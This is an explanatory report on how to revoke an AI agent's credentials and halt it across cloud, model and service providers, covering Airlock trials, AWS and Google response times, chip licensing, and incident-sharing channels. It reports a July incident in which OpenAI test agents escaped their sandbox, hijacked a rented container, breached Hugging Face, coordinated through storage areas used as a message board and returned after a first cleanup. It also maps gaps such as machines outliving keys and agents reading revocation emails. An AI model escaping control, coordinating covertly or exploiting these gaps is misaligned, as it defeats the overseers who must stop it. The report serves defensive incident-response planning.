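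One proposal is that every job should record which grant it relies on. When somebody withdraws that grant, the job may continue only if another valid grant covers exactly the same work and the system approves the job again. The service that would run the job must also block anything that still relies on the old grant. In a small test on one computer, cancelling the task did not stop a job that was already scheduled, even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. Withdrawing the grant without a block at the service also failed. The job stopped only when the researchers withdrew the grant and the service blocked the job. No outside provider took part, so the test shows that the logic works but not that real services would follow it.

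Harm can also spread through data, without any agent exceeding its permissions. If a hijacked office agent changes the bank details on an invoice, the bookkeeping agent may read them and pass them on using the accountant's valid grant. Removing the office agent doesn't correct the details that the bookkeeping agent has already read.

Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to deal with this. It records what each agent reads, follows the bad data forward from the agent that produced it, and holds back only the work it has reached. They compared it with the cancellation commands in A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other, in 42 runs with a planted fault:

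| Response | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, pausing every affected agent | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, blocking only selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

These results make a strong case against cancelling only the agent that caused the alert. But Airlock started with the correct source of the fault, which responders often have to find first. It also requires every message and action to pass through software that the operator controls, and it isn't designed for agents that try to evade it. When the researchers spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, Airlock's central record fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided harm after the alert.

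### Ending a session or removing the agent

Ending an agent's session leaves its registration in place. Removing the registration, which South calls de-provisioning, is meant to be permanent. The company's identity provider deletes the agent's record and sends every connected service an instruction to remove the agent from its access lists. Someone also has to take over or shut down whatever the agent owned, such as files and rented machines. A draft extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and delete staff accounts across many services, would let them do the same for agents.

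If the firm withdraws the office agent's access on Saturday and restores it on Monday, the delivery agent may get its access back too, because nobody revoked the office agent's grant to it. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares this design, which leaves such grants in place, with one that deletes an agent's outgoing grants as soon as the agent loses its own authority. Deleting them is safer after a hijacking, because otherwise grants made by the hijacker could take effect again when the agent's access is restored.

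Responders should work out who depends on an agent before they delete its record. Choi and colleagues prove that a list of who has access today isn't enough for this. With ten agents and one permission, at least 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) different patterns of grants give the same access now, but any two lead to different results after some future series of revocations. The system has to keep enough of the record of who authorised whom to tell these patterns apart.

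Asking an AI model to work this out from a summary would also be unwise. The researchers gave four models pairs of cases with the same current access but opposite correct answers. With short extracts from the event history, each model got both answers right in at most two of 16 pairs. When the researchers also supplied the correct decision from a trusted record, each model got 15 or 16 pairs right.

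Removing an agent from the records doesn't stop its sub-agents' programs either. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that sub-agents may keep running unseen after their supervisor is terminated. They recommend that a supervisor shut down its sub-agents when it is shut down itself, but a rogue supervisor might not do so, and one that crashes can't. They also suggest a time limit on each agent and a cap on how many can run at once. These are more dependable because the platform can enforce them.

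### Agents from different organisations

Inside one company, a single identity provider can keep a full record of which agent passed access to which. The firm, the accountant and the haulier share no such system, and each may know only about the grants it made or received. VERA lets the storage company check a revocation without consulting a central authority at that moment. But the organisations must agree to this before an emergency, because the storage company must already have each organisation's public key and the group must have signed a common list of agents.

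Even with an agreement, a change may reach an agent too late. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days. Partway through, its owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer can't undo the purchase alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the agent's authority again just before it committed would have prevented the deal.

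South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, as well as how long the credential lasts. If the delivery agent's token allows 20 reads, the agent can make no more than 20, even if it works fast and revocation comes late. This limit is easy to enforce when one storage company counts the reads. If five companies accept the same token, they need a shared count, or the agent could make 20 reads at each.

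On the open internet, there may be no agreement. Reid and colleagues point out that no organisation has the authority to issue identities to every agent there, and that people who run their own agents can't be forced to adopt a common system. An agent that loses its access under one name can return under another and request access again.

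## Can the computers an agent runs on be taken away too?

An agent needs a working computer to return under a new name. If the computer belongs to a cloud company, the company can switch it off or cut its network connection, whatever credentials the agent still holds. But the company first has to find the right machine, which may be in use by an innocent customer. Nobody has the same power over a computer in a private office or a home.

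### Why a machine can outlive its key

A cloud company checks a customer's credentials when it receives a request, such as one to start a machine, but the machine doesn't need those credentials to stay on. If the building firm's administrator removes the permissions of the office agent's cloud role, the cloud company will refuse the agent's requests, but the agent's program will keep running. It can still call the model and read the firm's mail, because it does so with credentials that other companies issued.

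AWS's automatic response to a leaked key does not shut down machines that are already running, including any that a thief started. The quarantine policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks the key's user from starting machines, creating more keys and calling models on Bedrock. AWS says the aim is to limit fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources". In the test of a single leaked key, Xebia found that some of the stranger's requests succeeded even after AWS had applied the block, because a new policy takes a moment to reach all of AWS's systems.

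Google Cloud's instructions for customers with leaked credentials also list revoking the credentials and deleting unauthorised machines as separate steps. Even disabling a person's whole Google account may not stop a machine. Google groups a customer's machines and data into projects, and according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a project keeps running after Google disables one owner's account as long as another owner is still active.

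### Blocking, stopping, deleting and suspending

A cloud company, or a customer with enough permissions, can act on the machine itself in several ways.

| Measure | What happens to the agent | What investigators still have |
|---|---|---|
| Block the machine's network traffic | Its program runs but can't reach outside services | Disk and memory |
| Stop the machine | Its program ends until someone restarts the machine | Disk |
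| Delete the machine | Its program ends and the machine can't be restarted | Usually only copies made beforehand |
| Suspend the whole account | Everything the customer runs there ends | Stored data, until the company deletes it |

Blocking the network is often the best first step. The office agent calls a model at another company, so without a connection it can't get its next instruction. Investigators can then examine the program while it is still in memory. Blocking is less effective if the model runs on the same machine, because the agent can keep working on whatever data it has there.

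Deleting a machine too early destroys evidence. AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity* advises customers to copy a machine's disk before deleting it if they need it for an investigation. It also advises checking every AWS region for unfamiliar machines, since an intruder may have started some in a region the customer never uses. AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance* recommends deleting and replacing a machine if the customer can't find and stop the suspicious activity on it.

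OpenAI used several of these measures in July. On 20 July, after stopping the tests, it temporarily blocked programs in the affected research environment from all outside network access. It also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster those machines belonged to. OpenAI is now developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or test, so evidently even an organisation that owns both the agents and their environment can lack a quick way to stop everything at once.

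### What AWS and Google promise to do, and when

An outsider who notices a misbehaving machine has to report it to the company that hosts it. AWS accepts these reports only through a web form or by email, according to its *Abuse reporting FAQs*, and has no interface that lets another company's software send them automatically. For a report on several machines, AWS asks for each one's IP address (its numerical address on the internet), the time of the incident and the relevant lines from the network log.

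AWS then works out which customer is responsible, partly from who was using the address at that time, according to its *Abuse notice FAQs*. It emails a notice to the account's main contact, and to its security contact if there is one. If the customer doesn't respond within 24 hours, AWS may block the machines or suspend the account. The customer can ask for more time.

Suppose AWS hosts the office agent's computer. The ledger company reports the computer on Saturday night, and AWS sends its notice at once. The notice goes to the firm's administrator, who is offline until Monday, so the 24 hours pass without a reply and end on Sunday night. At the July agents' average rate of 163 actions an hour, an agent could take about 3,900 actions in that time. AWS may act sooner, but it doesn't promise to act even after the 24 hours are up.

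Google Cloud may suspend a project without warning if a violation creates an emergency security issue. Suspension shuts down everything running in the project and locks its users out. The owner can appeal, and Google Cloud says it answers most appeals within two business days, so a shop that Google mistakenly suspends on a Friday evening might wait until Tuesday for an answer, without access to the project's data. After nine months of suspension, Google marks the project for deletion.

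These times mostly cover how long customers have to respond and how long their appeals take, rather than how quickly either company stops a machine after a stranger reports it. Xebia's test measured a time of 67 seconds, but that was for restricting a key that AWS could recognise automatically. Judging whether a machine is doing something harmful takes longer, and mistakes can harm customers. One customer commented under AWS's guidance that false reports of spam had interrupted their business.

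A colleague of the person who set up the machine may not be able to intervene quickly either. If a Google project doesn't belong to an organisation and its only owner can't be reached, Google Cloud won't consider giving a colleague access until it has tried to contact the owner. It waits at least three business days, or 72 hours, after each attempt, for up to a week in total. The wait protects owners from project theft, but it is far too long when a rogue agent needs to be stopped.

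### Six places to stop an agent

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, identifies six places where somebody can intervene, and the agent's computer is only one of them.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What can keep going |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model company | Instructions the model has already given |
| Connections to tools and services | Operator | The program, which may try another tool |
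| The server running the agent's program | Operator or cloud company | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model company | The program, and requests it has already sent |
| The chips in those servers | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying chips and not running them |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Programs elsewhere, and everything already done |

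The agent's program and its model usually run on servers belonging to different companies. If the cloud company stops the office agent's computer, the model keeps running for other customers, as it should. If the model company shuts down the model's servers instead, every copy of the agent loses access to the model, and so does everyone else who uses it. Cancelling the firm's key for the model is much more precise, but it works only if the agent has no other key.

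Cutting the electricity is the bluntest option. It can damage the logs that investigators need, as Perez points out, and it switches off everyone else's programs in the same building. Perez adds a seventh place that came to light in July, the channel a group of agents uses to communicate. OpenAI eventually closed that channel by disabling the storage areas its agents had used as a message board.

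None of these measures undoes what an agent has already done outside its own systems, such as sending emails, placing orders or changing a supplier's records. Perez proposes delaying some actions so that a person has time to step in. For example, a bank might wait before settling a large transfer, or a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable for a while. The office agent's unwanted orders would do little harm if suppliers waited until Monday to confirm them.

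Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. When nobody stopped an agent although it would have been possible, people usually lacked the technical means rather than the authority. The true share of unstopped systems is probably lower, because the database collects cases of harm and will miss many agents that somebody stopped in time.

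### Three parties on one rented machine

In the July incident, three organisations had some control over one machine. Modal, a cloud company, was hosting an application called CyberGym for a customer. Agents that OpenAI had developed and was running broke into the application and took over the customer's container, an isolated space for running a program. They first ran their own commands there at 08:30 UTC on 9 July. More than three and a half days later, at 22:59 on 12 July, they were still using the container and connected it to Hugging Face's private network.

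| Party | What it could stop | Why it might not have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Modal, the host | The container, or the customer's whole account | Nobody had broken into Modal's own platform |
| The customer | The application | It had to notice that strangers were using it |
| OpenAI, the agents' developer and operator | The agents and their models | It did not yet know what its agents were doing |

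OpenAI reports that the application could be reached without logging in, so revoking a credential, such as the customer's password, would not have been enough to shut the agents out of this machine. Modal confirmed that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers had been breached, so there may have been nothing to trigger its own alarms.

Hugging Face, a fourth party, could see only the traffic that reached it. If it had traced some of that traffic to Modal and reported it, the trail would have led to the customer, who was also a victim. Modal's best response would have been to stop that one container and keep a copy, because suspending the customer's account would also have stopped any legitimate work in it. OpenAI's agents would still have been running and could have looked for another machine.

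### What a customer's identity reveals

Cloud companies collect some information about customers when customers open and pay for an account, and may ask for more if something looks suspicious. Google, for instance, can require a customer whose billing account it has suspended to submit documents or enter a verification code. In an emergency, the company can use this information to contact the customer and may be able to link several accounts to the same person. If it bans a customer for running a rogue agent, an identity check also makes it harder for that customer to return under a new name.

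But the check identifies whoever opened the account, who may not be the person using the machine. Some customers are resellers with customers of their own. A stolen account is worse, because its real owner has already passed the check and the thief doesn't have to. At Modal, even a perfect check would have identified only a victim. To find out who was behind the agents, somebody would have had to trace the connections into the container back to OpenAI.

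A company that knows too little about its users may have to cut off all of them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Similarly, a cloud company that can't tell which of a customer's machines an agent controls may have to shut down all of that customer's machines.

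The law on checking cloud customers is patchy. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would not have covered an American builder or thief. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Both proposals were aimed at other problems, and a small agent that calls somebody else's model needs far less computing power than the California bill targeted. Perez found nothing about the servers an agent runs on in the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies surveyed, but the survey would not have included a general law on cloud customers.

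### Computers that no cloud company controls

All of this assumes that the agent rents its computer and its model from companies that will answer a request. But developers publish the weights of open-weight models, so anyone can download one and run it on their own hardware, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July. An agent run this way has no model key to cancel. Preventing the use of dangerous weights becomes very hard once they are public, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025).

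Such an agent still needs access to other people's systems to do most kinds of harm. If the office agent ran on an open-weight model in the builder's back room, the mail and ledger companies could still lock it out just as easily. They could not stop it from analysing mail it had already copied or trying other credentials it had found. Only someone who could reach the computer, or cut off its internet or electricity, could do more.

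Responders also can't act on accounts they don't know about. In July, they had to search for the agents' accounts and storage areas one by one, even inside OpenAI. A host may also be slow to answer, doubt the report, or refuse to help. If the host is in another country, a court order from the responders' own country may not bind it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran to test how officials might respond to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Participants acted as advisers to the US president. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. The scenario assumed that spread, so the exercises are not evidence that agents could achieve it. A more useful finding is that participants stressed the need to trace the attack to its source quickly,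 because they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out how responders might escalate in such a case. They would first isolate particular systems, then deny the agent computing power and shut down parts of the network, and as a last resort cut power to critical infrastructure. Cutting power could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so it would make sense only against an even greater catastrophe. Gruetzemacher also warns that a contained system may start up again when the restrictions end, so responders should remove the threat before lifting them. OpenAI's agents returned in a similar way in July. The framework doesn't cover detection, which was the longest stage in several of the real incidents.

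### Finding and licensing the chips

Some researchers want to make AI chips easier to find and switch off. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, graded how ready the technology was in July 2025. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that there is no working prototype or that important details are undefined.

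| Proposal | What it could add against a rogue agent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments | A list of who received the chips | High |
| Inspect data centres regularly | A check that the chips are where the list puts them | High |
| Control chips at the level of a data centre | A way to switch them off on site | High |
| Build location reporting into chips | The current location of each chip | Low |
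| Build usage controls into chips | A stop that doesn't rely on the host | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Some reach into homes and offices | Low |

The measures that Barnett and colleagues consider ready work best in large, known data centres, where responders can usually ask the owner to stop a machine anyway. The measures that would help most with hidden or uncooperative hosts are the least ready. The readiness grades are the researchers' own preliminary estimates and are more than a year old. They cover only technical readiness, so a "high" grade doesn't mean any government has adopted the measure.

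Location tracking could show that a chip is in a particular building, but not which program is running on it or who is sending that program instructions. Only the model needs powerful chips, so the agent's program can run on an ordinary computer that no chip register would list.

The most developed idea for controlling chips is an operating licence. Under a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, a chip would work only while it had a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Responders could stop the chip by refusing the next renewal, even if its owner wouldn't cooperate. Like a short-lived access token, the current licence would keep working until it expired. If a licence lasted a week and the refusal came at a random moment, the chip would run for another three and a half days on average, enough for about 13,700 actions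 at the July rate. As with tokens, a shorter licence would reduce the delay but make honest users depend more on the renewal system.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that versions of this technology already exist. That sounds more optimistic than Barnett and colleagues' "low", but the think tank also says existing versions need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, which makes the two easier to reconcile. It wants countries with access to advanced chips to ensure that all such chips include the mechanism. Chips already sold without it would presumably keep working, so even a successful scheme would take years to cover most of the chips in use.

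### Which agents revocation can stop

Revoking credentials works well against an agent that rents everything it needs and can't easily find replacements. The building firm's office agent, for example, uses a model that its operator can't run at home, and it can order materials only through accounts that five known companies control. Revocation also works well against a thief who wants the access itself. The outsider who ran models on METR's account lost free use of them once METR cancelled the key and closed the other way in.

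If an agent runs an open-weight model on a rented cloud machine, revoking its keys protects the accounts it was using but doesn't stop it. The cloud company can still stop it by shutting down the machine, so responders should contact that company and the key issuers at the same time. They should do the same whenever an agent can start new machines or create new credentials, because otherwise it may replace its access as quickly as they remove it.

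Revoking credentials only delays an agent that runs its own model on private hardware, or one on a hijacked machine whose owner nobody has reached. Each cancelled credential closes off one system and may force the agent to look for another way in, which gives defenders a chance to replace other exposed keys and trace the machine. The usefulness of the delay depends on whether the companies that each see part of the agent's activity can find one another before it regains access.

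## What channels already exist for companies to act together in an incident?

If the ledger company notices the office agent's strange orders on Saturday night, it can lock the agent out of the books without asking anyone. To stop the agent elsewhere, it has to reach someone at each of the other four providers who is able and willing to cancel the agent's credentials. Companies and governments already share news of AI incidents through several channels, but a company that receives a warning can usually ignore it.

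### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six large AI companies as members, thinks people often confuse three activities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, mostly before anything has gone wrong. It is usually voluntary, and everyone both gives and receives.
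- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body that a defined kind of incident has happened. The law usually requires it, and the information flows one way.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time and often with little information.

Revoking an agent's credentials is incident response. The Forum warns that having a way to receive reports doesn't mean being able to act on them, and that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the staff or plans to stop them.

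### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking. Members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026). The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but its May 2026 brief gives no figures for how quickly a warning reaches them.

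Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn under its agreement only for listed safety and security purposes. The list includes incident response, but only in the sense of working out procedures and countermeasures in advance. A member could use a warning about criminals who resell stolen model keys to improve its plans, but the published terms don't require it to cancel a key immediately. As a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

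The agreement would probably not have helped much in July 2026. Neither Hugging Face nor Modal was a member. OpenAI was, but it could not warn anybody about agents it had not noticed. In the building firm's case, the model company might belong to the Forum, and so might the mail and cloud companies if they are large enough, but the ledger company almost certainly would not. The Forum also brings together teams that work on AI model risks, and these may not be the people who cancel mail tokens at the weekend.

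The Frontier Model Forum wants to admit more AI companies and is exploring how to share information with governments. It told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### Sharing centres and government cyber agencies

Other industries have exchanged security warnings for much longer. American banks, hospitals and electricity companies run information sharing and analysis centres, which a presidential directive called for in 1998. A member that sees an attack sends the centre technical details, such as the internet addresses the attacker is using. The centre passes them to the other members, and each decides what to block. This works well against a thief who goes from one bank to the next. The office agent's five providers are in different businesses, so a warning might have to pass through several centres, and a small ledger company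 may not belong to any.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre devoted to AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share threat information with companies that run critical infrastructure. Whatever the project's current status, such a centre would warn companies but not give them orders.

Government cyber agencies also mostly give advice. After the July incident, Singapore's communications and media regulator, IMDA, published guidance for its sector, *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* (2026). It recommends that companies regularly revoke and rotate their tokens and change credentials widely after a suspected breach. It also recommends keeping an open-weight model ready for investigations, since commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face. This is sensible preparation for the next incident, but the guidance appeared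 after OpenAI had stopped the agents.

The US agency CISA can go further by issuing binding orders to federal civilian agencies, but it can't give such orders to private companies. In April 2024, after Russian state hackers had copied emails between Microsoft and US agencies, CISA used Emergency Directive 24-02 to order federal civilian agencies to reset any credentials that the stolen emails had exposed. A binding order to replace credentials across many organisations at once is close to what an agent emergency would need.

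### Deadlines that an agent can beat

Some governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines in Europe and two US states. The last column of the table shows how many actions an agent could take before each deadline, at the July agents' average rate of 163 an hour.

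| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Actions before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 3,900 |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 7,800 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 11,700 |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 19,600 |

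The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted less than 58 hours from the first leaked secret to the last recorded action, so a developer could have met a 72-hour deadline after the attack had ended. These duties also fall on the developer, which may be the last to find out. In July, Hugging Face, the victim, was the first company to recognise the intrusion, and a deadline for OpenAI could not have helped until OpenAI noticed it too.

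The Forum opposes tight deadlines, arguing that companies will send unreliable reports if they must report before they understand the cause. That is a fair point about full reports, although the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to write them. An emergency warning can be much shorter, because a provider protecting its customers needs to know which account or credential looks dangerous and why, but can wait for the root cause. The EU code makes early reports a little easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

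### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and describe rapid alerts as essential to prevent a chain of failures. They also see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in promptly sharing news of serious cyber and "AI control" incidents among companies, among governments, or between the two.

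They set no deadline for any of this and create no body to receive the alerts. On joint action, they recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover. The closest measure to containment is the developers' promise to build ways to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use.

That promise would apply to an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI controlled both the agents and their models. It would also let the model company stop serving the office agent, but it doesn't cover the agent's mail tokens or ledger key.

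The list of signatories has changed since the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with the declaration still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the US, China, Google and Meta have not signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complains that the declaration is too weak.

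OpenAI and Hugging Face, which took until 20 July to link their investigations, both signed the Paris Call. Only three of the Forum's six members, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are on either list. Amazon, Google and Meta are missing, so two of the largest cloud companies have made no promise under the declaration to pass on an alert.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI" (for "super intelligence") where the Chinese government writes "AI". The two countries also agreed to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November.

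The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said the channel should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would count, or what the other side should do after a warning.

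Companies don't belong to this channel. If an agent running on a Chinese cloud attacked an American company, the victim would have to persuade the US government to raise the matter with the Chinese government, which would then have to contact the cloud company. This is an indirect way to deal with one stolen key, but it may be the only way when the cloud company ignores foreign complaints. The channel could also keep either government from mistaking a rogue agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

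### What officials wanted in a simulated crisis

RAND's exercises help show why governments want such a channel. Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. Each run took two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

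In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. In both halves, the players discussed what the president should do.

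In all four runs, players wanted to shut down particular infected or vulnerable systems without shutting down everything, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do this. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and the government would have to rely on the networks' owners for much of its information. Any shutdown would also need help from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them abroad, and the players had no settled idea of how to coordinate with them at short notice.

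All four groups also wanted a back channel to China, set up beforehand so that people on both sides would already be familiar with the threat. One group pointed out that a rogue agent might have compromised the phone and data networks by then, so responders would need a separate, trusted way to talk. The same problem arises in smaller incidents. The office agent can read the firm's email, so it might see or delete an email asking the administrator to revoke its credentials before the administrator reads it.

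These findings show what experienced advisers would ask for, but are weak evidence of what companies could do. RAND invited officials, academics and think-tank analysts, so probably nobody in the room could have carried out a shutdown at a cloud or AI company. The exercises did not measure how long it takes to find the right person at five providers and get an answer. Responders would learn much more about that from a test with a harmless agent and real on-call staff, which would cost little.

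### Deciding when an incident is an emergency

A channel for emergencies needs a rule for when to use it. In July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' own safety policies didn't agree on how to escalate a problem either. The study, also from RAND, divides the work by role:

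- Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.
- Governments should agree with developers on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who raise concerns.
- Developers, government departments and public AI safety institutes should coordinate across industries and borders.

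California and New York passed their reporting laws later that year. There is less progress on a common threshold. In November 2026, Paris Call signatories were still only discussing the value of a shared classification, and the US and China had not published one for their channel.

Gruetzemacher proposes three severity classes, based on how much disruption is needed to contain an incident. The containment measures also depend on whether the AI is working against its controllers or is out of control by accident, for example because several systems are reacting to each other too quickly for people to follow.

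| Class | Disruption needed | If the AI resists control | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches; steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down networks; denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting off power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

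For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. They trip automatically, and people can reset them quickly. Against an AI that resists, people should choose each step deliberately, get higher-level approval for more severe measures, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Class 2 needs approval from the top of government. Companies and regulators could set up circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but plans for an AI that resists need powers like those for national security.

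The office agent doesn't fit well into this scheme. It would do so little damage that it belongs in Class 0 at most, where Gruetzemacher expects a developer to be able to stop it without outside help. But stopping it takes five companies, and cooperation between organisations appears mainly in Class 1 and above. The classes measure how much responders have to switch off, and a revocation across many providers switches off very little while involving a lot of people. (Gruetzemacher wrote the framework for catastrophes, so this is a gap in its coverage and not an error.)

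Responders may also struggle to tell which column applies. OpenAI treated its first clean-up in early July much like a tripped circuit breaker and soon restarted the tests, but its agents turned out to belong in the other column. Until somebody has checked whether an agent will try to get around a block, it's safer to keep the block in place.

### China's emergency system

China already has a general system for emergencies and has begun to fit AI into it. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories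 and four severity levels, and the committee calls on providers to monitor continuously and act quickly.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety policies, in which a developer promises in advance what it will do if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability. They want Chinese regulators to make these policies compulsory. The promises would belong to the first two phases, prevention and monitoring, and they compare them to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes.

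Revocation is closer to a fire escape, so the researchers' proposal adds little to it directly. The Chinese system does offer a ready-made structure, with responsibilities assigned before the emergency and the same phases for every kind of disaster. The Paris Call and the Forum's agreement have no such structure. But the researchers are concerned with catastrophes that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The July incident would have fallen far short of that, as will most incidents in which an agent needs to be stopped.

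### Can anyone order a company to revoke?

The table sets these channels beside GitHub's secret scanning, which nobody designed for AI incidents.

| Channel | What it does | Who takes part | Speed | Can it make a private company revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing | Six AI companies | No published target | No published duty |
| Industry sharing centres | Sharing | Mostly companies in one industry | Varies | No, members decide |
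| EU, California and New York rules | Reporting | Large AI developers | 24 hours to 5 days | No, they require reports |
| CISA emergency directives | Response | US federal civilian agencies | Set in each directive | No, they bind agencies only |
| Paris Call | Sharing and reporting, with a promise on shutdown | Governments and AI companies | No deadline | No |
| US–China channel | Sharing | Two governments | "Prompt", but not defined | No published duty |
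| GitHub's secret scanning | Response | GitHub and issuers that join | Seconds | No, the issuer decides |

The Paris Call, the Forum's published account of its agreement, the US and Chinese announcements, and IMDA's guidance contain no requirement that a private company revoke an agent's credentials when another company or a government asks. The same is true of the reporting rules as Zhang and colleagues describe them. Companies may have agreed to such a requirement in private contracts or in the unpublished parts of the Forum's agreement, and a court can sometimes order a company to revoke credentials.

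GitHub's scheme can't compel anyone to act, but it is the fastest of these channels because many issuers have decided beforehand how to respond to a report. The ledger company can't use it on Saturday night because it has no leaked key to report, only unusual activity on an account. It would have to contact the other four providers one at a time, through forms like the one AWS uses for abuse reports, and each would decide for itself whether to believe a company it doesn't know.

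## What would a shared emergency revocation mechanism need in order to work?

The ledger company would have an easier time on Saturday night if all five providers had agreed beforehand how to ask each other for help. An emergency revocation mechanism is a standing arrangement in which one verified request leads many providers to cut off an agent. No public scheme seems to do this yet, so this section analyzes a possible design rather than describing an existing service. Identifying the agent is harder than sending the request quickly, because providers know accounts and keys, not agents.

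### Direct requests, a hub or a shared list

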